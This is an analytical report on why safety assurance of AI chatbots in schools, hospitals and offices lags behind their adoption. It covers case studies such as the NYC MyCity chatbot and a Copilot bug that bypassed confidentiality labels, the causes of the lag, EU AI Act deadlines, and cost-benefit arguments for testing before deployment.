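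When Mamdani made his announcement, the chatbot had remained online for almost 22 months after the reporters' findings. If nobody ever judged it safe for its purpose, its assurance lag never ended, and the city just stopped using it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* examined the wider MyCity project and concluded that the city had managed the project and its contractors poorly. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, with well under 1% going to the chatbot. The chatbot's errors may therefore have had as much to do with how the city ran its technology projects as with language models.

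### Microsoft Copilot in the office

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside the software that office staff already use, so it can summarise their emails and documents. The UK government ran trials of it before deciding how widely to adopt it. In the largest trial, from October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's own evaluation, over the same months, found that 72% of users were satisfied but found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

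The measures in these trials were chosen carefully, and the second trial's conclusion was unfavorable to Microsoft. But the trials relied heavily on users' reports of their own time, and people aren't very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help. More importantly for assurance, a user who is pleased with a quick summary has no reason to ask whether Copilot should have been able to read the emails behind it.

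Organisations can label emails as confidential and set rules that prevent automated tools from processing them. On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault that let Copilot's chat feature summarise such emails anyway, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The fault affected messages in users' sent and draft folders. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began releasing a fix in early February, Windows Central reported.

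The fault is easier to establish than any harm it caused. The emails were in the users' own folders, so a summary did not necessarily reveal anything to someone who wasn't allowed to see it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless states that the unauthorised processing led to privacy breaches. A control had clearly stopped working, and organisations had relied on it when they decided that Copilot was safe to use. An insurer, for example, might have allowed Copilot only because the labels would keep medical letters out of it.

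Nobody could have predicted this fault from the 2024 trials, and it may not have existed then, but a routine check could have caught it. An IT department could put a dummy email with a confidential label in each folder of a test account, including the sent and draft folders, then ask Copilot to summarise each folder and see whether the dummy text appeared. It would have to repeat the check after updates. The check takes a few minutes, but only someone who doubts that the labels work would think of doing it.

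### What these cases can prove

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. Tessa shows that a successful trial does not guarantee a product will stay safe through later changes, and the Copilot fault shows that a security setting can stop working after an administrator has switched it on. Cases also show step by step how something went wrong, which helps other institutions decide what to test.

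Case histories, like incident counts, can't show how often things go wrong. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a chatbot, 20 have a serious failure, and journalists report 5 of those failures. Readers see the five failures but not the 980 organisations that had no serious failure, because those aren't news. A hospital that tests an AI scribe, finds that it confuses drug names and decides not to buy it isn't news either.

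Chatbots that face the public are also likely to be overrepresented among known failures, even if the ones that staff use internally fail just as often. Anyone could open MyCity or Tessa, ask a question and post a screenshot of the answer. An error in a clinical note stays in a confidential record, and one in an insurer's internal summary may never be seen outside the office.

The same bias may affect the record of how these failures came to light. An activist exposed Tessa's advice, reporters exposed MyCity's, and patients noticed errors in their own notes. When an institution finds a mistake early, it usually fixes it without telling anyone, so such mistakes rarely become case histories. These cases are therefore weak evidence that institutions hardly ever find their own mistakes.

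## Why assurance trails commercial release

Chatbots have an assurance lag because schools, hospitals and offices could mostly start using them first and assess them later. Slow testing alone doesn't create a lag. New medicines take years to test, but their lag is negative because testing comes before sale. Several mechanisms could make the delay for chatbots long. The two with the strongest evidence are that suppliers replace models quickly and that chatbots arrive inside software institutions already have. Case histories also support a third, that several parties share responsibility and each can leave the checking to another. Explanations based on pricing, or on waiting for someone else's test, are plausible but have little direct evidence. The law's slowness relative to technology and the lateness of Europe's rules explain less of the lag so far than they seem to.

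### Unequal speeds

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. Now the pollution is obvious, but changing the car means changing the many technologies that have grown up around it.

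If the dilemma explains assurance lag, institutions should discover harms only after use has spread, and then find it hard to change course. Some harms fit the first prediction. A trial with 100 patients can't detect a rare danger, and doctors may come to trust a scribe too much only after months of good notes. Other failures don't fit, such as the MyCity chatbot's legal errors, which a simple test before launch could have found. Croy objects that ignorance about a technology is rarely complete. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars. Similarly, the Turkish experiment had ended almost three years before Google opened Gemini in Classroom to all ages, so schools already had some evidence of what happens when a chatbot gives pupils the answers.

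The second prediction has mixed support. New York and Los Angeles reversed their policies for a whole school year, so control was still possible in 2026. But most British GPs who used scribes in 2025 relied on the same product, so withdrawing it would have disrupted many surgeries at once. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that Collingridge advised keeping options open in such situations and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Croy replies that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth buying. A surgery that kept a second scribe under contract would pay every month without knowing whether it would ever need the backup.

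*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides the ability to control a technology into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. With chatbots, different parties hold these from the start. A head teacher can switch off a chatbot tutor but can't examine its model. The developer, who can change the model, doesn't see the class. Control can therefore be difficult even when a product is new.

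Legal scholars describe a related difficulty called the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster and faster while legislatures, regulators and courts do not speed up. If so, some products will fall under outdated rules and others will have no effective oversight. Both have happened. England's clinical safety standards don't adequately address AI, and California's education department has no authority to decide which AI programs a district may use.

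The faster pace of commercial release can't explain why institutions skip checks that the rules already require. Most of the digital tools in the English freedom of information study had no safety case on record, although the rules were years old and most of the tools presumably change more slowly than chatbots.

### How quickly versions turn over

An assessment takes time, and the supplier may replace the model before anyone finishes it. Suppose an assessment takes *a* months, each version stays in service for *v* months, and use begins on the day of release. The share of the version's service life that the assessment covers is

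max(0, 1 − *a*/*v*).

| Time to assess (*a*) | Service life of the version (*v*) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0% |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | about 88% |
| 2 weeks | 16 days | about 13% |

The two-week rows rest on the assumption that the institution reuses old evidence. It reruns the earlier test cases on the new version, looks at what has changed and judges whether the first assessment still holds. This is reasonable for a modest update, but not for one that changes what kind of program the chatbot is, as happened with Tessa.

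An institution also takes time to reach the 88%, because it needs some evidence before it can carry any forward. Suppose a school starts with no evidence and its supplier releases a version every four months. The school finishes its six-month assessment of the first version two months after the second has replaced it. A two-week retest of the second version then gives the school six weeks of cover before the third arrives. After another two-week retest, it has cover for the rest of the year. This adds up to five of the first twelve months, or 42%.

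An institution could instead wait to use a chatbot version until it has finished assessing it. If the assessment takes six months and each version is available for a year, a hospital would get six months of assessed use from each version. If each version is available for only four months, the hospital could never use an assessed version unless it reused evidence from earlier ones. Frequent version changes therefore disadvantage careful institutions the most.

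Developers release models quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If Google had spaced the releases evenly and a supplier had moved its product to each one, the supplier would have used each of the first three for about 16 days. Even with the two-week retest, each model would have had test results for only its last two days or so, an eighth of its time in use.

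But few suppliers would do this, because a new release doesn't always replace an old one. Neon scored one point more than the previous model, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' general index. Google still offers Carbon for the hardest long projects and sells a third model, Hydrogen, for quick everyday work. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a fourth, Argon, was missing from the line-up Google published with Neon. Google had not necessarily withdrawn Argon, but a supplier that had just built a product on it might well have wondered how long it would last.

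The pace of release also varies by type of model. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google released its fast, cheap models in quick succession but had still not released its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in September, after promising it for June. A homework tutor is more likely to run on a fast, cheap model than on a flagship, so the models that pupils use may change more often than the best-known ones.

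The 0% row looks unusual for an institution that controls which version it uses. Wolfrath and colleagues found that developers had seldom withdrawn a model by the time a biomedical paper mentioning it came out. A hospital that keeps the same version often has a year or more to test it. The row is more realistic when the supplier, rather than the hospital, updates the model, as many suppliers do.

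Turnover of product versions is a well-supported explanation for why safety evidence goes out of date, but it doesn't explain why many products have no assessment of any version.

### Prices and commercial incentives

Public bodies tend to examine a supplier when they have to spend money. They may have to invite bids, and they can ask each bidder for evidence of safety. A free product can avoid this process. eMarketer's *Gemini goes to school* describes how Google and OpenAI competed for students by giving away their premium AI plans, with Google concentrating on schools and OpenAI on colleges. Google also made Gemini Education the default tier for school accounts, with higher usage limits than its consumer plans.

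If free pricing causes a lag, free products should have fewer assessments than paid ones, but none of the surveys or audits compares the two. The case histories suggest that procurement is a weak safeguard anyway, because institutions can demand evidence when they buy a product but don't have to. Los Angeles and New York both paid for their chatbots, and neither city has shown that it tested its chatbot properly before launch.

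Google's motives for investing in schools are clearer than their effect on safety. Parabola Center's campaign page *Student-First AI Policy* quotes an internal Google slide, disclosed in court documents and reported by NBC News: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Google had publicly denied this motive. In Education Week's *What Does Big Tech Want From Schools?* (2020), Google product manager Zach Yeskel said the company did not invest in schools to win future customers, though he added that businesses were also choosing its office software.

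The slide is good evidence that people at Google saw early loyalty as valuable. It doesn't show how much that view influenced the company's decisions, or that it led anyone to test less. A company that hopes to keep a child as a customer for life also has a reason not to harm that child. The loyalty motive better explains why a company would offer schools a chatbot at a low price than why the safety evidence comes late.

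Introductory discounts can also give suppliers a more direct reason to move quickly. Willison notes that the prices of Argon and Carbon were due to double on 1 December 2026, when their introductory discount ended. Both had come out no earlier than about the end of September, so the discount lasted nine weeks at most. A supplier that took six months to test a new model would have missed it. It is unknown whether any school or health supplier switched early for this reason.

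Developers sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short in internal safety tests. The tests covered problems such as deception but not teaching or clinical notes, so a pass would not have amounted to assurance for a school or hospital. The cancellation still kept the version institutions already used current for longer, which gave them more time to assess it. The extra time was short, because OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

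Competitive pressure on developers is real, then, but its effect on assurance lag in institutions is only plausible.

### Software that institutions already have

Most institutions check a product when they decide to acquire it. If a supplier adds a chatbot to software that a school has used for years, the school may never make such a decision. Its list of approved products stays the same, although one of them can now do something that nobody assessed. Gemini in Classroom reached many American pupils this way.

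If this explanation is right, adoption should depend on which software an institution already has, even among otherwise similar institutions. Everson and colleagues found this pattern in American hospitals. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals with Epic's electronic health record already used generative AI inside it, compared with 15.6% of those with Oracle's and 14.3% of those with Meditech's. Epic's customers include many large teaching hospitals, which adopt more new technology anyway. But after adjustment for size, teaching status and other characteristics, Epic hospitals were still 21.9 percentage points more likely than Oracle hospitals to be using generative AI or planning to within a year (95% confidence interval 16.3 to 27.4).

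Among hospitals that were using generative AI or soon would, however, Epic hospitals were only 3.5 percentage points more likely than Oracle hospitals to have started already, and that difference could be due to chance. The timing was more closely related to whether a hospital already got its predictive AI from its record supplier. Hospitals that were used to turning on the tools that came with their record system seem to have done the same with generative AI. They may have done so because bundled tools were convenient or because their supplier had the tools ready earlier, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

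None of these figures shows that hospitals test bundled tools less. The best evidence for that comes from the small UPMC survey, in which some leaders said AI was hard to test when it was part of a supplier's platform. But bundling can lengthen the lag even if testing takes just as long, because hospitals can start using the tool sooner. If a hospital starts a six-month assessment of a scribe when it begins installing it, a year-long installation leaves time to finish the assessment before the scribe is used. If installation takes an afternoon, the scribe could be in use for almost six months before the assessment is done.

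Default settings should have a similar effect. Gemini in Classroom was on by default in some districts, while Microsoft's Copilot was off by default. Comparing how many districts assessed each product before pupils used it would be a good test of whether defaults affect assurance as well as adoption.

Bundling could also make assurance easier. Epic supplied about half of American hospitals in 2024, so one careful assessment of its scribe could have given thousands of hospitals a starting point, if someone had paid for the assessment and shared it.

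### Waiting for someone else's test

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it without using it up and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A published chatbot test is close to a public good. Every hospital can read the results, even if it paid nothing, so each has a reason to let another hospital do the testing.

Suppose 100 hospitals are considering the same AI scribe. A thorough test costs £50,000, and knowing the result is worth £10,000 to each hospital. The result is worth £1 million to them together, but no hospital would pay for the test alone.

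The problem persists even if the result is worth £80,000 to each hospital. Any of them would now gain £30,000 by testing, but it would gain the full £80,000 if another hospital did it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Let *c* be the cost of the test, *b* its benefit to each hospital and *n* the number of hospitals. A hospital that tests gains *b* − *c* for certain. One that waits gains *b*, unless the other *n* − 1 hospitals all wait too, in which case it gains nothing. If the hospitals can't coordinate and all behave alike, the two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody tests at all is then

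(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that no hospital runs a test is 39% with two hospitals and 62% with 100. Adding hospitals makes a test less likely because each one relies more on the others to do it.

Real hospitals talk to each other, and chains decide for many sites at once, so these percentages are only illustrative. The argument also applies only to tests that others can reuse. A hospital can't learn from another hospital whether its own doctors read draft notes carefully.

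If the mechanism matters, institutions would probably publish few reusable tests, and most of those available would come from organisations with another reason to run them. This is roughly what has happened. Common Sense Media tests products as part of its work for families, academics publish tests to advance their careers, and suppliers test to help sell their products. The Chinese hospitals that announced DeepSeek deployments published nothing that others could reuse, though some may have had no proper test to publish.

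England's clinical safety rules already offer a solution, which is a safety case that the manufacturer writes and hospitals can reuse. But the NHS organisations had a manufacturer's safety case on record for only about a quarter of their deployments. For the rest, the problem was that the manufacturer had not written one or the hospital had not obtained it, rather than that each hospital had to pay for its own test.

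Free-riding explains an assurance lag only when an institution uses the product while it waits for another's test. A hospital that also waits to use the product has no lag, and some of the American hospitals that evaluate AI most thoroughly may have started later for this reason. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but it needs something else, such as bundling, to bring the product into use.

### Who has to act

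*Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), a paper in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, describes a hypothetical patient who follows a chatbot's advice about how urgent a symptom is and is harmed by a delayed diagnosis. The clinician did not write the advice, the institution had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the supplier disclaims clinical liability. The paper calls this an "accountability vacuum", because all three have a plausible defence and nobody had agreed beforehand to answer for such a failure.

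The gap between release and assurance is older than language models, as the paper acknowledges, but chatbots make it worse. One product can do many tasks, so its use easily drifts beyond what was approved. Its persuasive writing also makes a tired reviewer less likely to question its output. And because a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, a hospital may be responsible for a version it doesn't know it is using.

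Shared responsibility can delay assurance because each party may assume that another is doing the checking. If so, failures should cluster where one party's work ends and another's begins, and several of the case histories fit this pattern. The charity behind Tessa believed its agreement with the supplier ruled out generative replies. An NHS organisation assumed suppliers would provide safety cases without being asked. In Los Angeles, the safety of the district's chatbot depended on moderators employed by a company that was running out of money. These are selected cases, but the same kind of gap appears in organisations that otherwise have little in common.

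Uncertainty about liability could also prevent a safety assurance lag, rather than cause one, by delaying adoption. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) says it is unclear whether clinicians, institutions or developers are liable when a model's recommendation causes harm, and argues that regulatory uncertainty holds back adoption. A cautious hospital may refuse to use a product until its lawyers know who would pay for such harm.

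Naming a responsible party also does not guarantee that anyone does the work. NHS England's warning of June 2025 set out who was liable for a non-compliant scribe, but many GP practices still lacked a safety officer to carry out the assessment. Mourão and Juliasse cite research showing that the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when a wider system fails. A GP who signs the note is in that position, despite having little control over how the scribe works.

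In their view, European law also leaves the gap open. It requires institutions that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep logs. But it doesn't require a hospital to decide, before using a particular chatbot, which party is responsible for each foreseeable failure. Their paper draws on published research and rules and has no new measurements, so it can't show how much delay the gap causes. The case histories do show that divided responsibility lets checks go undone. Measuring the effect would require comparing institutions that assign each task in advance with others that don't.

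### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document the system and assess whether it meets the law before selling it. Those duties were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them when it came into force on 27 July. National Law Review reported that month that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

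The sector alone doesn't determine whether the duties apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the Act covers only specified uses in fields such as education and employment. For schools and health services, the main examples are these:

| Use | High-risk under the Act? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admissions, marking pupils' work or detecting cheating in exams | Generally yes | 2 December 2027 |
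| A tutor that assesses pupils and uses the result to steer their learning | Generally yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A chatbot that only explains a topic when a pupil asks | Usually not | Not applicable |
| Triage of emergency patients | Generally yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | Generally yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A diagnostic chatbot that needs outside certification as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
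| A scribe that only drafts notes and is not a medical device | Usually not | Not applicable |

Some systems have even longer to comply. If a stand-alone high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which have a separate entry in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. That deadline could matter for many state schools and public hospitals. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major changes afterwards, even ones that would make the product safer.

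The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement doesn't apply to the transparency rules for systems that interact directly with people. A school's chatbot must still make clear that it is AI, but this doesn't show pupils whether its answers are safe.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, according to the law firm CMS. The pacing problem had also affected the drafting of the Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that Parliament and the member states then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act will take full effect only in 2028.

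More time may not solve the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment gave the EU time without fixing them. Supporters of the original duties could also worry about the delay, because suppliers and regulators might let the extra 16 months pass and then ask for more.

The postponement of the EU duties could cause new lags, but it can't have caused those that began before August 2026, and nearly all the evidence on schools, hospitals and offices comes from before then. How much the postponement matters depends on what the duties would have achieved. Without enforcement, they would probably have worked more like England's safety-case rules than like the licensing of medicines.

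### Is adoption slow where mistakes are dangerous?

These explanations all assume that institutions adopt chatbots quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that adoption is slow in work where mistakes are dangerous, however fast the models improve, because organisations take years to change how they work and safety rules slow them further, for good reasons. If this is right, assurance has time to catch up where it is most needed.

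Generative AI has spread rapidly through American hospitals, but its most common use was documentation, and far fewer hospitals ran a chatbot for patients. The American data therefore fit the slow-adoption argument better than the overall adoption rate suggests.

The Chinese data fit it less well. Most of the DeepSeek deployments that leading hospitals announced were meant to help with diagnosis. An announcement doesn't show that doctors relied on the system, but these hospitals were at least willing to install it for a high-stakes task within months of its release. The reported popularity of OpenEvidence among American physicians suggests that individual professionals can also move faster than their employers.

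The lag depends largely on which tasks institutions consider dangerous. A hospital may treat an AI scribe as paperwork and adopt it quickly, while spending a year evaluating a tool that suggests diagnoses. Yet one scribe dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result. If institutions are careful only where the danger is obvious, assurance will lag most in work that looks routine, which is where most hospitals have started using AI.

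## Testing before rollout or learning during it

An institution can test a chatbot before anyone relies on it, or it can start using the chatbot, watch closely and fix what goes wrong. Few people hold strictly to either approach. Campaigners who want testing first allow exceptions, and developers who favour learning from use still test their models before release. They disagree about whether it is worse to delay a useful chatbot or to adopt a harmful one, and therefore about how long pupils and patients should wait.

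### The case for a pause in schools

Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) is the most prominent proposal to test first. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, and more than 250 experts and organisations want a five-year pause on generative AI for pupils from preschool to the end of high school. They argue that the benefits are mostly potential, that nobody knows the long-term effects on children, and that it is unclear who is responsible for any harm. They therefore invoke the precautionary principle, which requires those introducing a product to show first that it is safe.

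The coalition would readmit products that improve learning without doing pupils' thinking for them, protect privacy, can't be used for cheating, never replace teachers and "demonstrate absolute safety". It also wants a permanent ban on any product that fails safety testing during the pause. Governments would use the pause to arrange independent audits, register the products already in use and set up a vetting process for new ones. Supporters point to the slow response to phones. "It took more than 10 years to ban cell phones from schools," Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy told Fortune (2026).

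No trial can prove absolute safety, because even a very large one that finds no harm leaves some possible risk. Taken literally, that standard would make the pause permanent. The coalition also says that pupils who study with a chatbot do worse in tests even when the chatbot withholds answers. But in the Turkish experiment, pupils with the hint-giving tutor did about as well as those without a chatbot. That result isn't evidence of harm, though it is a good reason to ask suppliers for evidence of benefit.

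Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) turns the call for a moratorium into rules a district can adopt. A district that adopts them must, within three months, stop using or piloting generative AI products with pupils and tell its technicians to switch off AI features in other software. It may make exceptions for legally required disability support, for a health condition if a healthcare provider states in writing that the product is necessary, and for curriculum aims that pupils can't meet without AI.

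The moratorium ends after five years unless the district extends it, even if no one has produced the evidence by then. Because it stops pilots, the districts that adopt it can't supply much of that evidence themselves. Adult testers could still check a chatbot tutor for harmful replies, but they couldn't show what children learn from it.

The Parabola Center developed the Student-First AI Policy with Fairplay and another group, and presents it as the long-term next step. Under the policy, a district would vet each product and require independent evidence that it is safe, protects privacy and works. The center wants districts to act now because once AI is part of daily school life "it will be difficult to disentangle them", which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The groups it consulted included the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, with 117,000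 members. The union's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) argues for keeping AI out of public education "until we fully understand its risks and dangers".

Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) takes a milder position. It supports limits on general-purpose chatbots but would keep narrower tools with vetted content, such as translation for pupils learning English. "AI for pupils" covers products with very different risks, and a district can test a translation tool much faster than a chatbot that will discuss anything.

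### Earned delegation in health care

Mourão and Juliasse propose a similar rule for health services, which they call earned delegation. A hospital may let a language model influence care only after meeting three conditions. The evidence must be strong enough for the clinical risk and come from the setting where the hospital will use the model. Clinicians must have the time and authority to question or reject the model's output. Someone must already be responsible for each foreseeable failure. Strength in one condition can't make up for weakness in another, so a very accurate chatbot that nobody has time to check would not qualify.

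The hospital records all this in a charter before use begins. Mourão and Juliasse illustrate it with an imaginary chatbot that advises patients how urgently they need care.

| Charter item | What it requires for the urgency chatbot |
|---|---|
| Intended and excluded use | Adults only, with no use for children or mental health crises, or in place of a clinician's assessment |
| Risk tier | High, because a wrong answer could delay urgent care |
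| Validation | A test on local patients in which nobody acts on the output, repeated after any model change |
| Named people | A safety officer at the supplier, the deputy medical director and the head of emergency services |
| Human oversight | A clinician confirms every decision, and uncertain or alarming cases go to a named doctor on call |
| Equity audit | A monthly check of underestimated urgency by age, sex and language |
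| Audit trail and review | A log of every input, output and override, a monthly safety review and a quarterly independent audit |
| Suspension | Triggered by too many underestimates in two monthly reviews running, or by one very serious case |

The person in charge must suspend the chatbot within one working day of a confirmed breach, and it can go back into service only after new tests and written approval. Few of the institutions in the case histories had a rule this specific. New York, for instance, left its business chatbot running long after reporters had exposed its errors.

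The oversight item also requires the hospital to track how long clinicians spend on each review and how often they overrule the chatbot. If they start agreeing with it almost every time, they may have stopped checking, or the chatbot may be right. To tell the difference, the hospital would need someone to re-examine a sample of the approved cases.

Nobody has yet tried the charter in a working hospital or calculated its cost. Mourão and Juliasse acknowledge both limits, and that no patients, health ministries or frontline staff from poorer countries helped to develop it.

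### The case for learning from use

Developers argue that some faults appear only when people use a system. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a different policy, iterative deployment, or gradual release. The policy is based on the view that AI improves continuously rather than in one sudden jump. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

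There is good evidence that tests before release miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had not caught. Penda's staff in Nairobi likewise found out only by watching clinicians at work that the tool's advice often came too late.

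But a developer profits from early release and learns mainly about problems it can see. It may learn from its logs that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, but not that a class did worse in an exam three months later. The people who bear the risk may also gain little from what the developer learns, since the improvements arrive in a later version.

Waiting can also do harm. If Penda's tool worked as well elsewhere as it did in the first Nairobi study, a clinic with 1,000 visits a month that spent six months testing it would have about 430 more visits with a treatment error than if it had started at once. It is uncertain whether patients would have been healthier, because the later trial found no clear difference in outcomes. Kraai, who directs innovation at a Massachusetts school for boys, argues in *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools* that "waiting carries its own risks", because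 pupils may leave school without having learned to judge AI while adults were there to help. Kraai also accepts that a pupil of 12 or 13 who goes without chatbots for a year will have other opportunities to use them. But a patient whose illness a doctor misses during that year may not have another chance to be treated.

Another objection is that bans move use elsewhere. TeachAI, which publishes guidance for education systems, calls broad bans "a futile effort that widens the digital divide", since pupils with their own devices keep access and the rest lose it. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, makes the same point about personal accounts. Bans are also hard to enforce on school devices. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results,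 which are hard to avoid reading.

Kelly Clancy, who helped write Fairplay's statement, calls it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. Clancy has a point about young children, because a six-year-old is much less likely than a sixteen-year-old to open a private account. A ban in primary schools therefore probably prevents more use than it displaces. None of these writers measured how much use shifts to private accounts when a school restricts it. Fairplay's model moratorium leaves unapproved use to a district's other rules.

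### A simple calculation

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and a short calculation can show which ones. Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault with probability *p*, and testing would find that fault with probability *d*. If the institution starts using a faulty chatbot, it loses *l* a month for *M* months, until use reveals the fault and the institution withdraws the chatbot. A sound chatbot benefits the institution by *g* a month, and testing delays that benefit by *T* months.

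Testing first saves something only if the chatbot has a fault and the test finds it, so the expected saving is *p·d·l·M*. A fault that the test misses does the same damage either way. The delay costs something only if the chatbot was sound all along, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)·*g*·*T*. Testing first is better when

*p·d·l·M* > (1 − *p*)·*g*·*T*.

Suppose a chatbot has a one in ten chance of a serious fault, and six months of testing would find 60% of such faults. The fault causes a monthly loss of 20, while a chatbot without it brings a monthly benefit of 1. If use takes a year to reveal the fault, testing first is clearly better, because it avoids 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 × 12 = 14.4 in losses and forgoes 0.9 × 1 × 6 = 5.4 in benefit. If use reveals the fault in three months, the avoided loss falls to 3.6, and starting at once is better. The two choices are equal at four and a half months,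 so with these numbers monitoring can replace prior testing only if it finds and stops a serious fault within that time.

| Situation | Expected saving | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of testing, fault found after a year of use | 14.4 | 5.4 | Test first |
| Six months of testing, fault found after three months | 3.6 | 5.4 | Start now |
| Five-year pause, fault found after a year | 14.4 | 54 | Start now |
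| Five-year pause, fault found after ten years | 144 | 54 | Pause |
| Five-year pause in which nobody tests | 0 | 54 | Start now |
| Two-week retest of an update, with a 2% chance of a fault found after three months | 0.72 | 0.49 | Retest |

The numbers are invented, but the rows show what each side has to assume. Haimson's comparison with phones implies that schools could take ten years to recognise and stop a harm, in which case even a long pause is worthwhile. Supporters of a pause also doubt that chatbots do pupils much good. If the monthly benefit were below about 0.27 instead of 1, a five-year pause would be better even if use revealed faults within a year. People who expect large benefits and quick detection can oppose a pause while caring just as much about children.

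By this calculation, a pause without testing gains nothing. The independent audits are therefore the most important part of Fairplay's proposal, and a district can't carry them out alone. The last row of the table supports the charter's rule about updates, because a quick retest can be worth doing even when a fault is unlikely.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula uses averages, which can hide irreversible harm. It treats a loss of 20 in each of 12 months the same as a single loss of 240. But if a chatbot leaks a child's records or persuades someone with chest pain to stay at home, switching it off later doesn't undo the damage. A hospital could reasonably refuse to accept a small chance of a death to save many hours of paperwork, even if the average favoured doing so. Unlike a death, a decision to wait can be reversed, so there is reason to give testing extra weight when the worst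 outcome is severe.

The formula also adds up benefits and losses that fall on different people. A scribe saves the doctor time, but an error in the note harms the patient, so the total can be positive even if patients as a group lose. A hospital could do the calculation separately for patients and staff, and should hesitate if only the staff gain overall. A school ban raises a similar problem, because any benefit it prevents would have gone mostly to pupils who have no access at home.

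Slow effects on learning are even harder to detect, because they can look like benefits at first. The plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment improved practice scores but lowered exam scores, so a school that monitored only practice scores would never have found the harm.

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, may be facing this problem now. It gave pupils in their last two years of secondary school a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had developed with Estonian education experts to support reasoning. Brookings reports that after a year teachers were saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administration, but 73.4% agreed that pupils could produce high-quality work without being able to explain its reasoning. Pupils were lukewarm about the tool, and many said they asked AI before asking a teacher.

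These are survey answers, with no comparison group of pupils who went without the tool, and even before it was available, some pupils handed in work they couldn't explain. The answers are still a good reason for Estonia to test what its pupils can do unaided.

### Releasing a chatbot in stages

Most institutions can let a chatbot influence more people as the evidence improves, instead of choosing between a long wait and a sudden launch. The World Health Organization's guidance, which Artsi and colleagues summarise, recommends evaluating a model on representative data before use and monitoring it continuously afterwards, with a way to update or withdraw it.

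A hospital can begin with silent running, in which the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. An AI scribe could draft notes for a month while doctors wrote their own, and comparing the two would soon reveal common errors. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits and only 33 were free of errors. GPT-4 is old, but a hospital could run the same check on a current model without sending any patient a faulty summary.

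Silent running can't show how people respond to the output. The same paper describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians in which a language model alone was about 90% accurate, but physicians who used it were no more accurate than those who didn't. Silent running also doesn't work for a tutoring chatbot, which has to talk to a pupil before there is anything to assess.

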